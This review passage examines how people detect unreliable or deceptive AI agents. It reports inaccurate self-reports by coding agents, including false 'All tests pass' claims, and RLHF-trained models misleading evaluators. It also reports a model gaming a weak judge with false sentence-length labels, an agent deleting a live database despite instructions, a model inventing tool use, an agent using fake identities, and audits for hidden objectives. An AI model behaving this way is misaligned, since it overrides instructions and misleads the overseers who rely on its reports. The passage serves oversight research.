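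Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the session, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. The experiment did not measure whether participants would have acted on an answer, and a rating just above the middle of the scale doesn't show whether they would have. The researchers also made the AI more convincing by removing the explanations that another AI had rated least trustworthy. An attacker could do the same, but explanations from an agent that makes an honest mistake would not be filtered this way.

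### A week of conversation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on online scams, includes a small test of whether people can detect a deceptive AI when they have several days to judge it rather than a single explanation. For seven days, 22 people texted with two new acquaintances, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent, built mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI.

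Participants trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007 for the overall score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. It was weaker on the reliability scale, which is closer to what an overseer needs to know, and could more easily be chance there (p = 0.076). On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten of the 22 participants installed it when the AI asked, and four when the human asked.

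That last comparison is weak because the partners recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, for different reasons. The human partners were also university staff doing an assigned task after six hours of training, and they may have been less attentive than the AI. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, and one described it as "a very good listener." The experiment therefore shows that an AI can win more trust than a moderately motivated stranger, but not that an AI is more persuasive than people in general.

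When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, this corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9, much higher than in most of the experiments on explanations. Gressel and colleagues attributed the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias can explain the participants' confidence, but they could not have chosen correctly so often unless the conversations contained real cues. The AI had forgotten one participant's name and introduced itself twice to another, and people had accepted its excuses.

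In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, this looks like a failure to detect or use cues that were relevant and available. Participants did much better once they had a specific question to answer, but it was easier than the one people face in everyday life because participants knew that exactly one of the two was an AI. Asking the agent directly did not help. One participant had asked whether her friend was using AI to write his replies, and she believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

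### Training that rewards approval

An AI can also become misleading without an attacker or an instruction. If the earlier argument about mimicry is right, training on human approval should be enough to cause this. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the technical name for this kind of training.

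The researchers trained two small models from 2023. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after the training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. The ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers checked the answers against those of careful readers who had no time limit, and checked each program with a large set of tests.

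For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, which are programs that imitate human raters so that people don't have to rate every answer during training. They used a specialised model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot replies. With both reward models, and in the programming tasks, people approved of more answers after the training, though the share of correct answers barely changed.

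The approval and error rates together give a rough estimate of how much of the extra approval went to right answers and how much to wrong ones. Accepting another wrong answer raises both rates, while accepting another right one raises the approval rate and lowers the evaluators' error rate. If the share of correct answers stayed constant, the changes were as follows, in percentage points of all answers.

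| Task | Change in approval | Change in evaluators' error rate | Implied change in right answers accepted | Implied change in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward | +6.0 | +15.6 | −4.8 | +10.8 |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | +7.4 | +1.0 | +8.4 |
| Programming | +14.3 | +14.4 | about 0 | +14.4 |

Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, so people had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more likely to approve. With the specialised reward, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

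Wen and colleagues also compared how often people accepted the model's answers before and after training, using only questions that it got wrong both times. With the specialised reward, readers accepted 41.0% of these wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. With the general reward, they accepted 46.7% before and 70.2% after. For programs, the rate rose by 18.3 percentage points. Evaluators also became more confident in their wrong verdicts.

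The question-answering model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. The programming model wrote programs that contained fewer of the mistakes people usually check for, were harder to read, and passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong. In an earlier trial, evaluators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem. It therefore learned to satisfy a simulated hurried reviewer, whose verdicts agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

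Time pressure probably contributed a lot. Readers had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. With more time, they might have caught many of the invented quotations. Current models are also far more capable than these two, and a developer can reward a coding model for passing thorough hidden tests instead of two simple ones. The size of the effect in 2024 therefore doesn't indicate its size in a present-day agent. The mechanism still applies wherever the people or programs that reward a model check less thoroughly than the work requires.

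The experiment also casts doubt on using deliberate deception as a stand-in for accidental deception in research. Earlier researchers had secretly trained a model to write flawed programs and built a detector that could tell almost perfectly, from the model's internal activity, when it was doing so. Wen and colleagues tried the same method on their own models' wrong answers, and it did no better than chance.

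### Blind audits

The evaluators in that experiment had only minutes to judge single answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether skilled investigators with several days could do better, even if they didn't know what was wrong. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly, and to hide this objective. The model had learned, for instance, that reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

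Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its internal parameters and training data all discovered its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

One failed team is weak evidence that conversation can't reveal a hidden objective, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The successful teams also had an unusual advantage. The training data included documents describing what reward models supposedly score highly, so a team that noticed a strange habit could search the data for its origin. If an objective arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

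Conversation was also of some use. In a follow-up, the model did not reveal its secret when it replied as the assistant, but it did when the researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation. Ordinary products don't let users do this. The developer who delegates a bug fix therefore has about the same access as the team that failed, plus the action log if she opens it. Unlike her, all four teams also knew they were there to look for a problem.

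## Records, interviews and incidents from agents in use

An action log lets a developer compare what her agent reported with what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) makes this comparison for 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. Yang and colleagues also drew their reports from SWE-chat. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions.

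The researchers compared the agent's plan, the software's log of the agent's actions, and the agent's final message, which they treated as its self-report. They sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading, writing and executing.

Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the code and run the tests. It reads the file, edits the code, reads a second file and edits the code again, but never runs the tests. It then reports, "I updated the code and ran the tests." The researchers' measures would give these results:

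| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to | The report accounts for one of the four actions, so omission is 75% |
| Recoverability | How well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone, from 0 to 1 | She would list one edit and one command. Half of her list is right, and it covers a quarter of the log, for a combined score of 0.33 |
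| Repair index | Share of the report's steps found in the plan, minus the share found in the log, in the same order | 100% − 50% = +0.5 |

A positive repair index means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work.

### Why short reports are not dishonest

On average, the agents' self-reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions, and a language model that saw only the report could rebuild about a fifth of the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call this thin evidence for deciding how far to trust an agent.

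These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all seven files" would count as mentioning one action. A report with four claims could therefore account for at most 7% of a 59-action log. Recoverability has a similar limit. A perfectly accurate list of four actions would score only 0.13 against such a log, close to the actual median of 0.14.

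The final message may also cover only the developer's last request, while the log covers the whole session. If the agent fixed a bug, reported the fix and then renamed a variable, the fix would count as omitted because the final message covered only the renaming.

A report that mentioned all 59 actions would be as long as the log and no more useful. An omission matters when the missing fact would have changed the developer's decision. She loses nothing if the agent leaves out ten file searches, but she needs to know if it never ran the tests. The omission score does not distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

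A report that leaves things out is also a weak sign that the agent's work will need correction. The paper's abstract states that omission did not depend on whether the work later needed human correction. However, the full analysis found that omission was slightly more common, by 1.6 percentage points, in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written.

### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

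Agents abandoned an average of 28% of their planned steps. When they kept to the plan, their reports tended to match the log more closely than the plan. The further they departed from the plan, the more their reports resembled it rather than the log. The correlation between departure and the repair index was 0.55. Across all sessions, the median index was zero, and 39% of reports had a positive index.

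This could mislead a developer who checks the agent's report against the plan she approved, because the two may agree even when the agent did something else. But part of the pattern could come from how the researchers classified the steps. They classified plans and reports by their wording, but classified the actions in the log by tool and command. If an agent planned to "check the tests", opened the test file and reported that it had "checked the tests", its plan and report might be classified as executing and its action as reading. The agent would then seem to have abandoned its plan and misreported its work, though it had done neither. The researchers checked by hand how well a language model had extracted the plans, but that check did not cover the classification.

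Developers were just as likely to change the agent's code later whether or not the agent had followed its plan (odds ratio 1.00, margin of error 0.74 to 1.35). This doesn't support the idea that an agent does better work when it follows its plan, but later changes are a crude measure of quality because developers also edit good code and overlook bad code.

### "All tests pass"

A false claim is more serious than an omission. In one session, an agent reported, "All tests pass." Its log showed twelve actions that read files or ran commands, but every command was a text search through the test files, and none ran a test. A developer who glanced at the log would have seen commands that mentioned tests, and she would have had to read what they did to discover that the claim was false.

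Other agents reported uploading changes when the log showed that they had only checked what had changed, or reported creating a pull request when they had only inspected an existing test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that such an agent may well have believed its report was true. Even so, the report gave the developer a reason not to check the work, although nobody had checked it.

The researchers tried to measure how common such claims are, but their method failed the test they set for it. When simple text matching could not connect a claim to the log, they had a language model judge whether the log supported the claim. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

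| | Model found support | Model found no support |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check found support | 29 | 7 |
| Hand check found no support | 37 | 26 |

The two agreed on 55 claims, or 56%. Given how often each found support, they would have agreed on 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

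Most of the model's errors were accepting claims that were unsupported. It accepted 81% of the supported claims and 59% of the unsupported ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. People who read reasoning traces in the false-trust study did about as well, although only the model saw the log.

The researchers report the failure and draw no conclusion from the model's estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. The hand check of 99 claims can't replace that estimate, because the researchers chose those claims to cover the model's different verdicts rather than to represent all reports.

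People judged the 435 reports in Yang and colleagues' sample, so it is better evidence of how common false or unsupported claims are. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports, and two or more in 100 of those. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

In many of these overstatements, the agent had done real work. One agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user that she could now see all the serious findings. But the page she was using still requested only 100, so the edit had no effect on her search. Because the agent had made the edit it reported, a log confirming the edit would not have revealed the problem.

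### When developers object

Once a user challenged a claim, resolving the issue took a median of three more messages from the user and about six minutes of recorded computer time, although some cases took far longer. These cases include only errors that somebody noticed.

The same limit applies to a much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, in which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, including most of SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of these episodes to be genuine.

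Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in about 3,640 of the 16,118 episodes (22.6%). Typically, the agent claimed that a feature worked or an upload had succeeded, and the developer replied that this was untrue. In 28% of these episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for example by reporting that it had met a condition when the log or the developer's next message showed otherwise.

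That comes to about 18 objections to inaccurate reports per 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues examined only one report per session and found false or unsupported claims in 37 of every 100 reports. The comparison is rough because the samples differ and Yang and colleagues also counted small errors that a developer might ignore, but it suggests that many inaccurate reports go unchallenged.

Inaccurate reports also made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. Yang and colleagues cite this as a sign of a growing concern, but the number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so inaccurate reports may have become less common even as their share grew. The share also did not clearly rise when code editor sessions and command-line sessions were looked at separately. Part of the overall rise may reflect a shift towards the command line, where inaccurate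 reports make up more of the episodes (27% compared with 20%).

Episodes may have fallen because agents improved or because developers noticed less. Developers objected about 5 times per 100 messages at the command line, where people tend to delegate larger tasks, compared with 13 in code editors. A record of objections can't show how much of this gap comes from better work and how much from less attention.

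Tang and colleagues found that 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution ended only after the developer pushed back, while the agent corrected itself in 3%. They take this as a sign that safety depends on developers. They may be right, but the study counted an episode only if the developer objected, which makes a high figure likely. It would miss any mistake that an agent caught before anyone complained.

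### How experienced developers decide what to check

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in the summer of 2025 rarely watched their agents work. Most gave agents small tasks and looked at the result. They checked more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When they did watch, they often relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

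To save time in reviews, they relied on four rules of thumb.

The first was to treat the plan as a guide to what the agent had done. One developer read only the plan and the result. Reading the plan is a sensible way to catch a bad approach early, but agents in SWE-chat abandoned more than a quarter of their planned steps. In the experiments on agent interfaces, people also mistook a reasonable process for a correct result.

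Many developers also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Several added that this works only if the tests are good, and one argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then ignore the code. This division of labour is reasonable if the tests cover what the customer needs, but it may fail if the agent also writes the tests or only claims to have run them.

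Skimming was another common shortcut. One developer glanced at the names of new functions and asked about any that looked unnecessary. He also checked that the agent's actions matched the reasons it gave. The second check can catch an agent whose actions contradict its reasons, but not one whose actions and reasons both follow from a false assumption.

Developers tended to trust agents in areas they did not know. One admitted that he usually had to trust the model when it used an unfamiliar library. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people also had the most trouble with hard questions.

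One developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. This is better than asking one agent twice if the two make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of tasks. But if both learned the same outdated advice about a library, they could both be wrong nearly 10% of the time.

Twelve of the interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. Dhanorkar and Passi expect less experienced users to struggle more. They also see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can check everything an agent does. The researchers did not compare the developers' judgements with the quality of the code, so the interviews can't show how often a shortcut led someone to accept bad work.

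### Declining attention

Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use the coding agent Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four engaged closely with the task during planning. Their attention dropped once the agent began producing a lot of text, and two looked away from the screen. At the end, they mostly checked whether the Excel file was correct.

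Afterwards, none of the four participants could recall how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. Recalling the number of functions is a poor test of oversight, because a developer can judge a script well without counting them. Not knowing what the code does is more serious, since a script that handles one file correctly might fail on the next. The one engineer who noticed errors in the output kept correcting the agent until the output was right, so a visible failure still drew his attention. The study illustrates how attention can fade, but with only four people and one task, it can't show how common this is.

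The decline may partly be a reasonable choice. A developer who helps with the plan can prevent an error before the agent builds on it, while reading every line of commentary may reveal little. But she may no longer be looking when the agent departs from the plan.

### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has far more data on what users do, though less on why. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval of every action in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

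Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there are other explanations. An agent that doesn't have to stop for approval may work longer in each turn, giving users more time to interrupt it. People who distrust the agent may also give up long before their 750th session, so the remaining users would look more trusting even if nobody had changed their mind.

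The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of the quality of oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own. Claude assigned these reasons, and Anthropic could not read the conversations to check them. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that a developer who says little may be disengaged or may have specified the task well, and that one who replies often may be sending automatic requests for corrections. To measure how well users tell good turns from bad ones, Anthropic would also need to know which turns were going wrong.

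An agent's pauses to ask questions could be a useful cue. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some awareness of difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment. The data do not show whether work without questions was more reliable.

### A dangerous command in plain view

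A permission request should be one of the easier things to judge, because it shows the command the agent is about to run rather than the agent's account of its past work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself mean that people are careless.

Anthropic published this figure with an experiment that provides better evidence. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the main result in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it. In terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the cue was relevant and available, but most people failed to detect it or act on it.

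Hyrax, a software vendor, reports, using Anthropic's figures, that testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of the drop could instead be because the testers who reached 50 requests differed from the others, for instance by clicking faster.

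Telling users to be stricter would not solve the problem. If the testers had refused 3% of harmless commands, as users of the product appear to, their d′ would be about 0.8. With the same d′, they would have to refuse about two-thirds of harmless commands to catch 89% of dangerous ones, the share that Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked. Auto mode uses a classifier, a program that decides which actions to allow. A fair comparison with people would also need to include how often it blocks harmless commands.

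Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. The experiment supports the claim about commands, but the rejection rates alone don't show that users read plans more carefully. A plan can be unsuitable in many more ways than a command to list some files, and a user may reject a plan just to add a detail.

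Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its auto mode works better than human approval. Willison agrees that constant requests for approval do not make people safe, but he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own systems, so the 13.6% may understate how often people stop dangerous commands in ordinary work. The rate would still have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on human approval to stop them.

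### Three incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database. When he questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion and told him that he could not restore the data by returning to an earlier version. Lemkin reported in public posts that he tried this anyway and it worked. Dhanorkar and Passi cite the case as an example of an irreversible error. The data was recoverable, but the loss might have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the agent.

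The agents in AgentSWE were much more reliable when they admitted failure than when they claimed success. Replit's agent correctly reported the deletion but was wrong about the remedy. An admission may make an agent seem honest, but the agent can still be misinformed about other things in the same message.

A few months earlier, in April 2025, the research organisation Transluce had reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model repeatedly claimed to have run computer code, though it had no tool for doing so. When testers questioned these claims, it often made up more details to defend them. In one case, it claimed to have used a laptop outside the chat. The testers could tell that the claims were false because they knew which tools the model had. A user who didn't know might have taken the detail about the laptop as a sign that the work was real.

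The model is now old, and its invented laptop would fool few developers. But the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined also include ordinary-sounding claims about actions the agent had not taken. "All tests pass" is harder to doubt because the agent usually could have run the tests.

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, described a case in which an agent used fake identities and an open-source maintainer still rejected its code. Maintainers decide which contributions a public software project accepts, and they can use a contributor's identity and history to judge whether to trust a stranger. The fake identities were a form of mimicry because they imitated these cues. The case shows that an agent with a false identity can still fail if the maintainer doesn't accept work on identity alone. It doesn't prove that the maintainer recognized the identities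 as fake, since code can be unsuitable whoever wrote it.

Researchers can't estimate from these incidents how often agents mislead people, because they would need to know how many tasks agents completed in the same period and how many of their reports were false. Incidents also become public only if someone discovers and reports them. People are more likely to notice a deleted database than a false "All tests pass", so the known cases overrepresent dramatic failures and leave out deceptions that nobody discovered.

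The session records give a better idea of how often the harm is serious. In 90.5% of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort or lost trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. But those records also leave out the false reports that nobody questioned.

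## Trials of signals that are harder to fake

Developers would miss fewer false reports if they had evidence that is harder for an unreliable agent to produce than for a reliable one. The action log is an obvious source, because the software around the agent writes it. Alan Chan and colleagues made an early case for activity logs, along with real-time monitoring and identifiers for agents, in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). But a log can contain dozens of actions, most of them irrelevant to the claim the developer wants to check. Several newer systems therefore link each claim to the part of the log that supports it.

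### What a claim should link to

The link a developer needs depends on what the agent claims. A link to the edit is enough if the agent reports that it edited a file, but if it reports that the edit solved the problem, the developer needs a link to a step that could have shown that it didn't.

In one case from Yang and colleagues, a user's program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before the program needed them. But the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server, because the new code discarded every block of database commands, since each one began with a comment. A link to the edit would have made the false claim look well supported. The agent needed to restart the server and check for the tables. If the log contained no such check, the agent would have had nothing to link to,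 and the user could have seen the missing link as a warning.

The step also has to concern the right version of the work. Another agent uploaded a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had closed more than an hour before the fix existed. Yang and colleagues classified 339 corrected claims, and in about 8% of them the agent had credited real work or information to the wrong source, object or version. They recommend that an agent claiming an outcome state the version, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and anything still unchecked. They have not tested whether such reports help readers make better decisions.

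### Systems that make the links

An agent can link to a source that doesn't support its claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, distinguishes evidence that an agent cites from evidence that someone has judged to support the claim.

*TRACER* (2026) attaches a record to every sentence of an answer. The record gives the tool call, the relevant passage in its output, and whether the sentence quotes the passage, summarizes it or is inferred from it. A reader short of time could start with the inferences. *VeriGraph* (2026), which is for data analysis, lets an agent attach a basic claim only to a result that already exists in the running program. This prevents the agent from citing a calculation it never ran, but the agent still words the claim and could misdescribe the result.

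Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe software that documents an agent's work without the agent's involvement. The software copies the session record unchanged, and a second AI model arranges it into a graph linking each claim to files, commands and tests. In one demonstration, a coding agent added a function to a Python library and its tests passed. The agent then checked how the library handles missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. Its final report mentioned one passing run, while the graph showed which run had tested which behaviour. The second model can draw wrong links, so the interface also shows the original records. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on two sessions but did not test whether it helps people find errors.

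### Explanations built from the log

Software can also write the explanation itself from the log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements, such as "find the youth ticket price".
2. For each step in the log, the model proposes which requirements the agent's next action treats as settled and what evidence supports them, with a pointer to the log.
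3. Fixed rules discard any proposal whose pointer does not lead to a suitable entry.
4. Further rules compare the agent's behaviour with the evidence and label any mismatch, and a model turns the result into prose.

If an agent calculates a family's savings without any youth price in its log, the framework should label that requirement "ungrounded". But the framework counts the agent's own written reflections as internal evidence. If the agent first wrote down a guessed price, the requirement could therefore be labelled "self grounded", which the framework treats as a match between behaviour and evidence. Readers would need to know that a "self grounded" requirement can be based on a guess.

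To test the framework, people reconstructed 32 runs by hand from the logs. The framework's reports matched 82% of the entries in these reconstructions, while the same language model, asked to fill in the same form directly, matched 6%. An entry with even one wrong detail counted as an error, so the 6% doesn't mean that the model invented nearly everything. The reconstructions also followed the framework's scheme, which may have favoured the framework. In a separate rating, people judged all 32 of the framework's prose explanations faithful to the log, compared with 11 of the 23 that the model wrote directly.

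This is good evidence that the record is better, but not that it improves oversight. Vineis and colleagues did not ask readers to tell successful runs from failed ones, and the framework, by design, does not assess whether the agent's final answer is right.

### Checking claims automatically

Yang and colleagues built a program, FaithDetector, that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the others, a d′ of about 3.1. Given only a simple request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4%, a d′ of about 2.0.

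Both results are far better than the d′ of 0.6 for the language model Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested, but that model judged only claims that simple text matching could not settle. Yang and colleagues defined the error categories, labelled the claims and built the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes. Even at this accuracy, about 12% of entirely sound reports would get at least one false alarm if the errors were independent, because the reports averaged nearly six claims each.

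### A small test with human reviewers

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller records help people find errors. They took a research paper generated from an AI agent's work, inserted errors that misrepresented the results, and gave eight reviewers an hour each to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record of the research and an audit agent, an AI model that searches the record and answers questions about it.

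| Average per reviewer | Paper and code | Record and audit agent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Other problems reported | 5.00 | 4.75 |

The reviewers with the record reported about as many other problems as the first group, so they seem to have become better at finding errors rather than just more inclined to complain. Some of those other problems may have been real faults, though. With four people per group, one or two unusually good reviewers could account for much of the gap. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the record from that of the audit agent, which made mistakes. In one session it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper.

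An experiment using only AI auditors suggests that the record helps them detect altered claims. The researchers altered 25 of the 50 claims in an agent's report and asked a model to find the altered ones. They measured its performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of altered claims the model caught with the share of its flagged claims that were actually altered. The model scored 0.97 with the record and 0.27 without it. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the low score without the record is probably due in part to the model flagging too few claims.

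How the record was organised also affected whether audits caught altered claims. Only five of nine audits caught one altered claim in another system's record, where the correct value was in the output of a notebook (a file that mixes code and results) rather than in the main results table.

### When the log itself misleads

In all of those tests, the record contained the truth somewhere. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) describes an archive's research assistant whose search tool returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 documents for 1920. An agent that reported 20 could link this false claim to genuine tool output.

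Jeffries gave AI agents the same search results with either incomplete wording like this or complete wording that stated the limits and sometimes told the agents how to handle them. For three of the four kinds of omission he studied, the complete wording reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points. He then showed AI verifiers prewritten false answers involving the same three kinds. The verifiers accepted them 90 times out of 90 with the incomplete wording and never with the complete wording. Clearer labels barely reduced the fourth problem, a mix-up between two numbering systems.

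In another test, he used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, and varied both the question and the evidence.

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted with the tool output alone | False answers accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Checking that a claim matches the log therefore doesn't show that the claim is true. The verifiers here were language models, and an archivist might have suspected that 20 documents were too few for a whole year. But a developer who doesn't know a tool's limits would have no reason to be suspicious. Better links wouldn't help, so the people who write the tools have to make them print their limits.

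### Time, and the tick nobody opens

Checking takes time even when people know something is wrong. In preparatory research for *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026), six people examined recordings of web agents that had failed. They took about five minutes per task to find the problem and another five to write guidance for the agent.

ReUseIt is meant to reduce this work by checking the web page before and after important steps, for example to see whether the form now lists two adults. Users can then check a few pages instead of watching a whole replay. Liu and colleagues report that nine users found the agent easier to monitor and were more willing to trust it. That doesn't show that users got better at telling when to trust the agent, particularly because the agent had also improved. Its success rate in a separate benchmark rose from 24% to 70%. The checks come from earlier attempts,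 so the agent has to run a task many times before the user benefits.

A busy developer might prefer a tick beside each verified claim, but she may then stop opening the evidence. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put green ticks beside completed requirements, participants caught no more wrong outputs and became more confident about the ones they accepted. Some HAT-Lab participants similarly took interrupting alerts as a sign that the system was safe.

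How much harm this does depends on how claims get their ticks. If the agent only has to supply a link, it can get a tick for a false claim as easily as for a true one. If a program as accurate as FaithDetector awarded the ticks, about one in 30 ticked claims would be false, compared with one in five claims overall. Accepting such ticks without opening them could be sensible for a prototype. But a report with six ticked claims would have roughly an 18% chance of containing a false one, again assuming independent errors, which is too high for code that handles payments.

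The ticks could also lose their value if developers train agents to earn them. Yang and colleagues warn that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of an agent's tools. In training, it learned to add assurances of success to that output. These assurances were in the evidence rather than in an agent's report, and they raised the model's scores from an AI judge without making it more accurate.

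Showing the evidence itself might be safer. If the agent that wrote "All clean" had displayed the linter's line beside the claim, the developer could have seen without clicking that the line didn't rule out errors. This would work only for evidence short enough to read at a glance.

### A separate channel for admissions

Logs show what an agent did but not always which instruction it knowingly broke. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to report this itself. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. This resembles a two-sided explanation, except that the model has to report what it did.

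A confession is only text, so only training can make it hard to fake. One reward model scores the main answer on everything developers want from it, such as correctness and style. Another scores the confession only on honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and receives more for the admission.

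In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why this could work even if the model can fool both reward models. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while cheating has a 50% chance. The model then earns more reward on average by cheating. Suppose also that a denial would fool the confession judge half the time. Admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, which is likely because the model can point to the cheat.

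In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training continued, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the letters. An equally weak judge graded the model's confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

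OpenAI reports a 4.4% chance that the model broke an instruction and did not confess, across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. This appears to be a share of all runs, not of the runs in which the model misbehaved. The share of misbehaving runs without a confession would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half of all runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

Almost all of the missed cases involved ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not detected. The training rewards a model for disclosing information it has, so it can't bring out errors the model hasn't detected. An agent that misreads a health check and concludes that its fix is running will honestly report no error. An agent misled by documents that an attacker has altered may do the same. Confessions therefore test integrity better than ability, but many false reports by coding agents seem to come from carelessness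 or misunderstanding.

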